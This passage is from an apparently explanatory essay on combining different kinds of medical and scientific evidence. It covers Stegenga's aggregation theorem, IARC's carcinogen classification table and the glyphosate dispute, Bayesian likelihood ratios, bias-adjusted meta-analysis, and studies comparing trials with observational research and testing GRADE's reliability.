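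Accuracy and speed are different goals for a model, whereas the methods in the influenza dispute were all meant to reveal the same fact. So these results show that Arrow's problem occurs in real data, but we can't tell much from them about how often it occurs when people combine evidence. There were almost no cycles among the accuracy measures, which if anything suggests that methods aimed at one fact will produce fewer cycles.

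### What the theorem establishes

Stegenga's theorem shows that anyone who combines rankings of three or more hypotheses must give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. It does not show that combining evidence is impossible. The main options have different drawbacks.

| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | One method always prevails |
| Majority vote on each pair | Cycles can occur |
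| Points for each place in a ranking | The order of two hypotheses can depend on a third |
| Weighted sum of scores | Needs degrees of support that are comparable between methods |
| Majority vote on single-peaked rankings | Works only where the hypotheses lie along a line |

The last option covers more of medicine than one might expect. A panel usually wants to know whether a drug reduces deaths, makes no difference or increases them, and these possibilities lie along a line. A study that best fits a reduction will normally fit "no difference" better than an increase, so its ranking has a single peak. The invented influenza cycle could arise only because the mathematical models broke this pattern, ranking the longest and shortest routes of spread above the one in between.

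But a rule can meet all four conditions and still be bad. Majority voting meets them when there are only two hypotheses, such as that hydroxychloroquine saves lives and that it does not. If the laboratory results, the Michigan study and RECOVERY get one vote each, and we count the laboratory results as favourable, the vote is two to one that the drug saves lives. A rule that gave trials more than half of the votes would get this case right, but it would be a dictatorship and would get the omicron antibodies wrong. Stegenga's theorem does not rule out a more specific rule that gets both cases right.

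## Can a decision table or a probability model combine unlike kinds of evidence?

Stegenga's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings. At least two methods use richer information and combine unlike kinds of evidence into one verdict. The World Health Organization's cancer agency grades studies of people, animals and cells separately, then looks up the combination of grades in a table. Bayesian statisticians turn each finding into a number and multiply the numbers. Both methods will always produce an answer, so they should be judged by how much that answer depends on inputs that people must supply.

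### IARC's decision table

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes panels of scientists to decide whether chemicals, viruses, jobs and other exposures can cause cancer. Nobody can ethically randomise people to a suspected carcinogen, so a hierarchy with trials at the top would be of little use. Under the current procedure, set out in the Preamble to its monographs (IARC, 2019), specialists grade three kinds of evidence, and the whole panel then agrees on a classification.

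Studies of people are "sufficient" if they show a link with cancer and the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". They are "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the panel can't rule those out. They are "inadequate" if they are too poor, too inconsistent or too imprecise to support a conclusion. (There is a further grade for evidence that suggests the agent does not cause cancer.)

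The rule for animal evidence is more concrete. The evidence is normally sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. One good study can be enough if both sexes develop more tumours.

Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent might cause cancer, for instance by damaging DNA. Panels grade it as strong, limited or inadequate. If it is strong, they also record whether it comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from other experimental systems. The table below simplifies IARC's version, using "weaker" to mean limited or inadequate.

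| Studies of people | Studies of animals | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in cells or animals, or weaker | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
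| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Weaker | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other systems, or weaker | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Weaker | Group 3, not classifiable |

An agent that clearly works like a known carcinogen can also go into Group 2A even without animal studies. Tumours in animals count for little if there is strong evidence that they arise by a mechanism that does not operate in humans. Some chemicals, for example, cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that human kidneys lack. An agent with only this kind of animal evidence goes into Group 2B if the human evidence is limited and normally into Group 3 if it is inadequate.

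That last rule is a local standard of relevance, which the officials in Stegenga's influenza case lacked. A trial-first hierarchy also has no equivalent of the second row, which allows evidence from animals and mechanisms together to make up for poor studies of people. IARC used that row to classify benzo[a]pyrene, a component of soot and tobacco smoke. Studies of people can hardly isolate its effect because people almost always encounter it in mixtures.

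IARC's groups describe how strong the evidence is, not how dangerous the agent is. IARC calls an agent a hazard if it can cause cancer at all, and uses "risk" for the probability of cancer at a given exposure. Processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1, although tobacco kills far more people. "Probably" in Group 2A means the evidence is stronger than for "possibly", but has no numerical meaning.

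A panel may still "exceptionally" choose a different group from the one that strict application of the table would give, if it explains why.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 an IARC panel of 17 experts from 11 countries put it in Group 2A. The panel graded the evidence that it causes cancer as limited in people and sufficient in animals, and the evidence that it damages genetic material as strong (IARC, 2015).

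The human evidence concerned non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. Several case-control studies had found more of it among people who used glyphosate products, but the Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators, had not. The panel thought this study had followed people too briefly for many cancers to appear. When the panel pooled all the studies, the link was statistically significant. The panel also found that tumours in mice became more common as the dose rose, and that some were of types rarely seen in untreated animals.

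Once the panel had graded the evidence, the classification followed automatically. Kathryn Guyton, an IARC toxicologist, explained in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* that sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in humans "would put the agent into group 2A". The panel used an older version of the rules, which graded mechanistic evidence as weak, moderate or strong (IARC, 2018), but the 2019 table gives the same result.

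In the 2019 table, the evidence of genetic damage changes this verdict only if it is strong in exposed people, in which case glyphosate moves to Group 1. A second panel might call the human studies inadequate, because the largest one contradicts the others, and think the genetic damage well established only outside human cells. The same table would then put glyphosate in Group 2B. If that panel also doubted the mouse tumours and the genetic damage, the result would be Group 3. Experts who apply the table correctly can therefore reach any of the four groups, depending on how they grade the evidence.

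### Why European regulators disagreed

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded later in 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) defended that assessment in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They worked for EFSA and the German institute that had prepared the review, so this is the regulators' own account. They attribute the disagreement partly to different data, especially long-term rodent studies, and partly to different methods of evaluation.

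IARC and the regulators used different data because they had different rules about what to admit. IARC uses only evidence that outsiders can inspect. Its panel left out some industry animal studies because the available summaries, in online supplements to published articles, were not detailed enough. Regulators see the full confidential reports that companies must submit. IARC may therefore miss sound studies with negative results, while outsiders cannot fully check the regulators' work. A table of grades cannot help anyone choose between these policies, because it applies only to studies already admitted.

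The agencies also addressed somewhat different questions. European approval covers glyphosate itself, while national authorities assess the products that contain it. IARC considered both, and people are nearly always exposed to the products rather than to glyphosate alone. IARC argued that experiments on pure glyphosate supported the findings in farmers, so the other ingredients could not explain those findings. EFSA also estimated the risk at realistic exposures, which IARC does not do.

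The European Chemicals Agency and IARC both classify hazards, and European chemicals law defines sufficient animal evidence in nearly the same words as IARC. The two bodies still graded the evidence on glyphosate differently, and the agency's risk committee decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant classification as a carcinogen. The common explanation that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk therefore can't account for the whole dispute.

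Part of the difference was statistical. In a hypothetical study, four groups of 50 mice receive evenly rising doses, starting from zero, and 0, 0, 1 and 3 mice develop a rare tumour. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the top-dose and undosed groups about 12% of the time, which is unremarkable. A trend test uses all four groups, and chance would produce a rise this steep only about 2% of the time. IARC's panel relied on trends. European assessors gave them less weight when direct comparisons were not significant and the extra tumours appeared only at very high doses. Both practices are defensible, and the term "sufficient evidence" does not specify which to use.

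New evidence has not ended the argument. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported that rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth developed more tumours of several kinds, even at doses that European agencies consider safe. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the chemicals agency's committee reviewed the study in September 2026 and kept its decision.

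In November 2026 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three reviews of existing studies on glyphosate and cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against pesticides, reports in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) that the reviews found strong evidence of a link in animals and some positive but inconsistent links in people. It says the US Environmental Protection Agency had used the same evidence to call glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic", and that the main difference was the protocol. Health Nerd read the same reviews and saw little support for a link in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026).

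Written rules did make a difference in the American case. In 2022 a federal court threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's cancer finding, partly because, according to the Center, the agency had departed from its own guidelines. Judges can more easily compare an assessment with the procedure the agency promised to follow than decide whether a chemical causes lymphoma.

### Must there be a mechanism?

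IARC's table allows studies of people alone to establish a cause. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that this should not be enough, because establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them.

The argument is that evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism each cover a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from confounding, as it did with coffee and pancreatic cancer, and evidence about how coffee acts on the body could have helped to show this. Evidence of one mechanism cannot establish the net effect, because other mechanisms may cancel it out, as may happen with bicycle-helmet laws.

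Critics point to treatments that worked before anyone knew why. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors of a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Most of his colleagues were unconvinced until germ theory supplied a mechanism. Defenders of the thesis say this is how medicine establishes causes. Critics reply that the colleagues were wrong to wait. Their argument seems stronger, since what doctors demanded is a poor guide to what they should have demanded.

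Defenders also answer that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A large, well-run trial can provide that evidence by making every other explanation unlikely. This answer protects the thesis from counterexamples but makes it much less demanding. IARC's first row might satisfy it after all, because once a panel has ruled out chance, bias and confounding, little except a causal mechanism is left to explain the association.

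Russo, Williamson and others turned the thesis into a programme called EBM+, which adds systematic appraisal of mechanisms to evidence-based medicine. Reviewers state the proposed mechanism, search for studies of each step, and grade that evidence alongside the trials. Checking each step is useful for drugs like hydroxychloroquine, where the laboratory result supported only one step of the mechanism. IARC's 2019 Preamble cites the programme's handbook.

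Mechanisms can also help researchers apply animal results to people, but this raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle. *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences*, by Fletcher, Landes and Poellinger, explains that researchers need to know that mice and people are alike in the ways that matter, but seemingly cannot know this without already knowing what a chemical does to people. Steel's solution is to trace the mechanism in the animal and compare only the stages where the species are likely to differ. For example, a toxicologist can check whether human kidneys contain a certain protein without exposing anyone to the chemical.

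EBM+ specifies which kinds of evidence reviewers should look for, but not how much good evidence of a mechanism should count against a discouraging trial. Reviewers need some common measure of strength to weigh the two.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Bayesian methods provide one. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that a chemical is under suspicion, and that a certain pattern of tumours in mice has a probability of 0.8 if the chemical causes cancer in people and 0.1 if it does not. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

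To update a belief, we express it as odds and multiply:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

If someone starts at even odds, a mouse study with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If a study of factory workers then points the other way with a ratio of 1/4, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. The model can combine studies of mice and people because it uses each result as a ratio.

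So far this assumes that the mouse study is relevant. Suppose that a toxicologist is unsure, and thinks that if mice are a poor guide for this chemical, the tumours had a probability of 0.1 whether or not it harms people. Let r be the probability that the study is relevant. The ratio is then

(0.8 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r)) / 0.1 = 1 + 7r

| Probability that the mouse study is relevant | Its likelihood ratio | Combined with the factory study | Probability of the hypothesis, from even odds |
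|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.425 | 30% |

A combined ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, and one below 1 counts against it. The ratio crosses 1 when r, the relevance of mice, is 3/7, or about 43%. Two toxicologists who agree about every observation will therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts r at 60% and the other at 30%.

Other inputs can matter as much. The calculation assumes that mice would rarely develop these tumours if they were a poor guide to humans. If many harmless chemicals cause them, the probability of tumours in an irrelevant study might be 0.4 rather than 0.1. With r at 0.5, the ratio for the mouse study then drops from 4.5 to 2.4, and the combined ratio from 1.125 to 0.6. The relevance of the factory study might also be doubtful, for instance if the workers wore protective clothing.

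The arithmetic does not supply r, so the toxicologists still have to judge how relevant the mouse studies are. But they need only decide whether r is above or below 43%, rather than argue about whether mouse studies "count". Whether r is 60% or 90% would not change which side the evidence favours.

The dispute over airborne Covid-19 shows how a likelihood ratio can account for something that a study's result alone leaves out. Suppose sampling damages viruses so badly that an attempt to culture live virus from air had a 90% chance of failing even if the virus was airborne, and was certain to fail if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, so the failure reduces the odds of airborne spread by only a tenth. The comparison with measles and tuberculosis gave people a reason to put the probability of failure as high as 90%.

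It also suggests an answer to Norton, who holds that local facts, rather than universal forms, justify inductive inferences. A Bayesian can agree that the facts about air sampling justify the inference, and add that they do so by fixing the likelihoods. The rule of multiplication is universal, but it settles almost nothing until someone who knows the subject supplies those likelihoods.

Begun (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal Evidence*, doubts that people can usually supply the probabilities a model needs. One example is the probability of the exact pattern of infections seen on a bus that carried one Covid-19 patient, if the virus spreads mainly through the air. Begun claims only that researchers often have no basis for a precise figure, not that the probability is meaningless. A rough range may still be enough. If every defensible likelihood ratio for the bus outbreak lies between 3 and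 30, the evidence favours airborne spread, and the imprecision matters only when other evidence of about the same strength points the other way.

Another problem is that the result depends on the starting probability. Someone who thought the chemical had only a 10% chance of being harmful would end at 18%, even with full confidence in the mouse study. In theory, enough data will overwhelm such differences, but Begun notes that this has not happened for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The choice of starting probabilities has repeatedly and strongly affected estimates of climate sensitivity, and climate scientists have objected to every proposed way of choosing them.

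### Adjusting studies for bias

Meta-analysis avoids some of these difficulties by combining only results on a common scale, which limits the range of evidence it can include. Begun points out that no average can summarise how much virus a cough releases and how long the virus survives in air, though both are relevant to airborne spread. Ordinary meta-analysis also uses each study's result as reported.

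Bias-adjusted meta-analysis corrects the studies' results before pooling them. In a version that Rebecca Turner and colleagues published in 2009, assessors describe the ideal study of the target question and list how each real study falls short of it, through flaws in its conduct or differences in its patients or treatment. They then estimate how far each shortcoming has probably shifted the result, and how uncertain each estimate is.

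Suppose that a large cohort study finds that a drug prevents 3.0 deaths per 100 patients, with a standard error of 0.5, and a small trial finds that it prevents 0.5, with a standard error of 0.8. Standard pooling weights each result by one over its squared standard error, which gives 2.3 deaths prevented (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1). Assessors then judge that confounding has exaggerated the cohort result by about 2 deaths, give or take 1. Correcting for this lowers the cohort result to 1.0 and raises its standard error to about 1.1, because the assessors' uncertainty adds to the sampling error. The pooled estimate falls to 0.7, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.9, so the drug may not help at all.

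This gives reviewers the formula for conflicting studies that GRADE lacks. It also improves on simply giving weaker studies less weight. Halving the weight of the uncorrected cohort study would lower the estimate only to 1.9, because the estimate would still include some of that study's bias. Gelman and O'Rourke (2024), in *Statistics as a social activity*, warn that weighting studies by their appraised quality "can be disastrous". But the whole correction in this example depends on the figure "about 2, give or take 1", which does not come from the data.

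Other models estimate bias from the pattern of the results. Hester (2026), in *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora*, reanalysed 175 outcomes from published nutrition meta-analyses, on subjects such as creatine, fasting and vitamin D. Hester analysed each outcome twice, first with an ordinary Bayesian meta-analysis and then by averaging over many models, with more weight on those that fitted the data better. Some of these models assumed a real effect and others assumed none, and some assumed that journals had favoured positive results or that small studies had exaggerated the effect. The second analysis often produced smaller estimates, and many effects that had looked meaningful no longer had clear support.

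With this approach, nobody has to guess the bias in each study, but the analyst still chooses the list of models and the starting probability of each. With only a few studies, those choices can matter a good deal. Hester also reports that Jung and Aloe found in 2026 that the results of their model, which adjusts separately for different levels of risk of bias, could be sensitive to the starting assumptions.

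### E-Synthesis

Evidence of a medicine's harms often comes from case reports, cohort studies, animal experiments and knowledge of how the drug works, a mixture that no meta-analysis can pool. Francesco De Pretis, Jürgen Landes and Barbara Osimani designed E-Synthesis, published in 2019, to combine such evidence. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked statements with probabilities attached to the links.

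The hypothesis that a drug causes a certain harm sits at the top of the network. Below it are the signs we would expect if it were true: the harm is more frequent among users, larger doses cause more of it, it follows the drug, and a plausible mechanism exists. Individual study reports sit below the signs they bear on. Each report is also linked to statements about its reliability and relevance, which depend on factors such as sample size, blinding and who paid for the study. When analysts enter a report, the probabilities change throughout the network.

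Unlike IARC's table, the network can use a weak case report without assigning it a grade, and it separates the strength of a finding from its relevance. But it needs many more numbers. An analyst must specify, for example, how probable a dose-response pattern is if the drug is harmful, and how far industry funding lowers a study's reliability. Few of these numbers have been measured, so experts would have to estimate the rest.

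### Is varied evidence stronger?

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent given whether the hypothesis is true or false. Two mouse studies with a ratio of 8 each would give a combined ratio of 64, but if the second paper only reanalyses data from the first set of mice, the correct combined ratio is still 8.

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that it can fail. In their model, a scientist gets two positive reports, either from one instrument used twice or from two separate instruments. Any instrument may be unreliable, in which case it gives positive reports at random. For some sensible starting probabilities, two reports from the same instrument support the hypothesis more strongly than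 reports from two separate ones.

The mouse example can reproduce this. Suppose each method has a 50% chance of being relevant, and compare two positive findings from one method with one positive finding from each of two methods.

| How an irrelevant method behaves | Ratio for one method used twice | Ratio for two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Positive 10% of the time, at random | 32.5 | 20.3 |
| Positive 40% of the time, at random | 4.7 | 5.8 |
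| Positive 10% of the time, and a repeat always gives the same result | 6.7 | 20.3 |

In the top row, an irrelevant method would produce two consecutive positives only 1% of the time. A repeated positive is therefore good evidence that the method is relevant, which makes both findings count for more. Positives from two different methods don't give the same reassurance about either method. In the middle row, an irrelevant method produces positives more often, so a repeated positive is weaker evidence that the method is relevant.

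The bottom row is probably closer to much of science. A faulty method tends to make the same mistake every time rather than err at random, as with the electron-microscope preparations that kept producing a structure that was not there. Repeating the method then does little to expose the fault, and using a different one helps much more. Even so, the thesis does not hold in general. Fletcher and colleagues report that Claveau and Grenier built models in which unreliability is closer to scientific practice and sources can be partly dependent, and that the thesis failed in many of those too.

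Heesen, Bright and Zucker proposed that a scientist who has several methods and doesn't know which is best should take a vote among them, adopting the answer that most methods give and breaking ties at random. Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, tests this on a case with three possible answers and three methods, one of them perfect and two no better than guessing. Picking one method at random gives the right answer 56% of the time, and voting gives it 63% of the time, but the whole improvement comes from lucky guesses in ties. Trpin recommends withholding judgement when there is a tie, which gives the right answer 56% of the time, a wrong answer 22% of the time and no answer 22% of the time, whereas voting is wrong 37% of the time. Whether withholding judgement is better than guessing depends on how much harm an error would do, and a health agency that must issue advice tomorrow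 may not be able to withhold judgement.

Begun objects that the methods' errors are often correlated. Climate models, for example, share some code, and researchers tune them to the same data. Agreement among ten such models may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones, and someone has to judge how much weaker.

### Where the judgement goes

People using a decision table exercise most of their judgement in assigning the grades and deciding which studies to admit. Those using a probability model have to judge the starting odds, the likelihoods, how relevant each study is and how far the studies depend on each other. Two competent teams can differ on all of these, so neither method fully replaces judgement.

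Moving judgement to an earlier stage is still worthwhile. A panel that uses the same table for every chemical cannot quietly apply a different standard to a popular product than to an obscure one, unless it misgrades the evidence. In the week it classified glyphosate, IARC's panel put the insecticide diazinon in Group 2A despite limited evidence in animals, because the mechanistic evidence was strong. Anyone who thinks that was too little evidence can object to the rule and ask which other chemicals would change groups if IARC revised it.

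A probability model lets a panel calculate how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes, which neither GRADE nor the table allows. In the mouse example the critical value was 43%. A panel could publish that figure with its verdict, so that readers who disagreed about mice could tell whether their disagreement changed the conclusion. In some cases it would not. If the factory study had a ratio of 1/20 instead of 1/4, the evidence would count against the hypothesis even at full relevance.

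People with so many settings to adjust may adjust them until they like the answer. Gelman and O'Rourke call it a paradox that combining diverse evidence requires flexibility, which analysts can abuse to dictate the conclusion. They quote the statistician David Cox, who thought that scientists advising the public or a government should not use prior information on contentious questions. They disagree, pointing out that nobody can estimate past temperatures from tree rings without prior knowledge of how trees grow, but they offer no general solution. They advise being open about which evidence went into a conclusion and which was left out. A panel could go further and fix its likelihoods and relevance estimates before seeing the results, much as reviewers following Core GRADE are told to predict differences between groups of patients in advance.

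Begun would use probabilities more sparingly. Researchers would write out each rival explanation of all the evidence, including the awkward results, and try to eliminate explanations by showing that a step in them is implausible. They can attach probabilities where they have a basis for them. For Covid-19, the known damage from air sampling weakened a step in the case against airborne spread. The method suits evidence that bears on a question only through a long chain of other claims. But two teams may disagree about which steps are implausible, and without numbers they will find it harder to tell how much they disagree.

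## When rules and expert judgement are tested, which does better?

Decision tables and probability models both need people to supply grades or numbers, so it matters whether people do this better by following rules or by trusting their experience. To test this, researchers need a standard for correct answers. Some have used randomised trials as the standard and checked other kinds of study against them. Others have looked at whether graded results held up in later research. Psychologists have the best standard, because they can compare experts' forecasts about individual people with what later happened to those people, but such forecasts are also the least like a review of evidence.

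### Does study type predict correct answers?

Cochrane has twice collected comparisons between randomised trials and observational studies of the same treatments. The first collection, by Anglemyer and colleagues in 2014, included 14 reviews covering 1,583 meta-analyses and 228 medical conditions, according to *Randomized controlled trials*, an article on vascular surgery. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) updated it with 47 reviews, 34 of which supplied figures for the main analysis.

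Both teams calculated a ratio of ratios, which is a treatment's risk ratio (or a similar measure) in trials divided by its risk ratio in observational studies. A value of 1 means the two kinds of study give the same estimate. The average was 1.08 in both 2014 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.22) and 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). So if observational studies give a drug a risk ratio of 0.80, we should expect trials to give it about 0.86.

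The average ratio can be close to 1 even when trials and observational studies disagree widely in individual comparisons. If the risk ratio from trials is twice the observational one for one drug and half the observational one for another, the two discrepancies cancel out on the logarithmic scale that meta-analysts use. The finding may therefore count less against ranking trials far above observational studies than it seems to. Toews and colleagues rated it as low certainty, partly because the reviews differed so much from one another.

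Bröckelmann, Balduzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence*, measured this spread in 129 cases where a systematic review covered both trials and cohort studies of the same question. For the 120 with yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, the average ratio between trial and cohort results was 1.04. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next such comparison would probably fall, ran from 0.63 to 1.71. If cohort studies suggest that a treatment cuts deaths by 20%, trials could plausibly find that it halves them or that it raises them by more than a third. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* reports the same pattern for 74 pairs of drug results. The results did not differ significantly on average, but in 43% of the pairs one was at least 1.4 times the other.

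The direction of the disagreements also varied with the cohort result. Where cohort studies suggested that a treatment helped, trials tended to find less benefit (average ratio 1.18). Where cohort studies suggested harm or no effect, the trials' results were lower (average ratio 0.81). These differences nearly cancel out in the overall figure. Some of this pattern would arise by chance, because sorting the pairs by cohort result groups together cohort studies that happened to err in the same direction. But people who notice a cohort study because its result is striking select in the same way, so they should also expect a trial to find less.

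The results of the Michigan hydroxychloroquine study and RECOVERY were far apart even by these standards. RECOVERY's ratio of 1.09 was 3.2 times Michigan's 0.34.

So study type is a good reason to be more or less confident in a result, which is the assumption behind GRADE's starting levels. But it doesn't reliably show whether a particular observational estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

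### Closer questions, closer answers

Trials and observational studies may disagree because one is biased or because they asked different questions. Bröckelmann and colleagues rated how similar each pair was in patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Only two of the 129 pairs were nearly identical. The prediction interval ran from 0.73 to 1.54 for pairs with similar questions, and from 0.45 to 2.21 for those that were only broadly similar.

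Vitamin D is one of the broadly similar pairs. In 68 cohort studies, people with more vitamin D in their blood had much lower death rates, with a risk ratio of 0.69. In 22 trials, vitamin D supplements made almost no difference (0.98). Confounding could explain the gap, since sick people spend less time in the sun. But a high blood level and a daily pill are also different things, so even a perfect study of one would not measure the effect of the other.

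The most careful attempt to separate these explanations is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that copied trials of medicines using American insurance records. Wang and Schneeweiss report on 32 trials in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). For each trial, the team looked for patients who met its entry rules and had just started one of the drugs being studied. They used more than 100 recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of getting one drug rather than the other, and matched patients whose probabilities were nearly equal. They registered the full plan before comparing outcomes.

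The matching could make a large difference. LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, found a hazard ratio of 0.87 for serious cardiovascular events. The insurance records gave 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. The insurance estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval in 66% of cases. In 75% of the pairs, the gap between the two results was no larger than sampling error would normally produce. If only chance separated the results, this would have been true of about 95% of the pairs.

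The researchers then split the trials into 16 that they had been able to copy closely and 16 that they had not. The correlation was 0.93 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. Three kinds of mismatch help explain the difference:

- Some trials began treatment in hospital, but insurance records don't show drugs given there. The copies could include only patients who survived to leave hospital and fill a prescription, so they missed any early effect.
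- Some trials of drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease made participants give up their existing treatment on entry, which can itself cause flare-ups. In one of these, IMPACT, the trial's ratio was 0.85 and the insurance study's was 1.13.
- In a few trials the benefit took a long time to appear, and patients in ordinary practice tend to stop taking their drugs sooner than trial participants do.

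In each case the insurance study answered a slightly different question from the trial, and it may have answered that question correctly. Under GRADE, this would count as indirectness rather than bias. So agreement rose partly because the questions matched more closely, and a reviewer who blamed every disagreement on the lack of randomisation would be wrong.

Relevance doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. The poorly copied trials also included three placebo-controlled diabetes trials. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary practice, so the team used patients on an older and much cheaper class of drugs instead, and expected differences in wealth to distort the comparison. In one of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, the drug had no effect (1.00), but the insurance records showed an apparent 19% reduction in risk. This discrepancy is due to confounding, which hierarchies were designed to guard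 against.

The researchers also split the copies into close and poor ones after they had seen the results. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) found in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials* that the three mismatches listed above could account for almost all the disagreement beyond chance. But they chose those three by searching 1,024 possible models with data from only 29 pairs, which makes it easy to find an explanation that fits by luck.

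A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang), collected 106 copies of trials, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer copies, so the general finding held, but the detailed explanation had less support. Making participants stop earlier treatment was unrelated to disagreement, and the best model of design differences explained only about 10% of the variation. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, only 9 of 21 copies of cancer trials agreed with their trials on both measures used. Those nine typically reproduced 80% of the trial's entry rules, compared with 52% for the rest.

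Almost all of these researchers knew the trial's result when they designed their observational copy. RCT-DUPLICATE did predict the results of two trials that were still running, and both predictions passed every test of agreement, but two is a small number. Hemkens and colleagues found less encouraging results in 16 comparisons where the observational study came out before any trial. According to Wang and colleagues, the trials' ratios for death were on average 1.31 times those in the earlier studies. With that average difference, if an observational study found a 24% reduction in deaths, later trials would find none.

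A ranking by study type would treat all 32 insurance studies alike, although half of them followed the trials closely and the other half did so only loosely. Somebody had to know what insurance records leave out and how lung patients react when they stop treatment to separate the two groups. But once the RCT-DUPLICATE team had written that knowledge down as criteria, other researchers could apply them to new studies and again find closer agreement. The criteria are a local standard of relevance, which experts could write only after working on the cases.

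### Do two raters give the same grade?

A grading system works poorly as a rule if the grade depends on who assigns it. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently apply GRADE to three reviews, on treatments for infant bronchiolitis, shoulder tendon tears and pain after hip fracture. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa cannot be calculated when one rater gives every item the same answer, so the table shows percentage agreement in those cases.

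| Domain | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder | Hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Agreement on consistency was mostly high because the raters relied on I², a number both could look up. They found precision harder to judge, partly because many of the outcomes had no accepted threshold for a worthwhile benefit. Some disagreements were about the rules themselves. One rater would give "low" to any question with some evidence and reserve "very low" for questions with none, while another would not.

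The perfect agreement scores for directness are less impressive than they look, because the reviewers had set aside much of what makes relevance hard to judge. They had decided to count only whether the outcome was a surrogate and whether the treatments had been compared head to head. They left out whether the patients resembled those the question was about, because published guidance disagreed on where that belonged.

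Other studies have found better agreement. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* summarises several and reports fair to substantial agreement on the overall grade, depending partly on the raters' experience. In one of them, precision was among the most consistently rated domains, the opposite of what Hartling's team found, while indirectness needed the most judgement.

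Mustafa and colleagues tested whether GRADE is better than having no rules, which none of the figures above measures. Their 2013 experiment is the most useful one on the question. They asked 25 people, 15 of them members of the GRADE Working Group, which wrote the rules, to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes twice, first by overall impression and then by following GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the members scored 0.27 with their impressions and 0.72 with GRADE, while the other ten raters, who were students, scored 0.31 and 0.66. The members therefore agreed with each other no better than the students did when both groups relied on impressions. The second rating may have benefited from a second look at the same evidence, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gain.

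### Do the grades predict anything?

Two raters can agree on a grade and both be wrong. If "high certainty" means what readers think it means, later studies should seldom change estimates graded high and often change those graded very low. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), using 160 bodies of evidence and the version of GRADE favoured by American government review centres. Two researchers graded each body of evidence, and the team checked whether its estimate stayed stable as further studies appeared. They compared the results with survey responses from people who write and use reviews about how much stability they expect from each grade.

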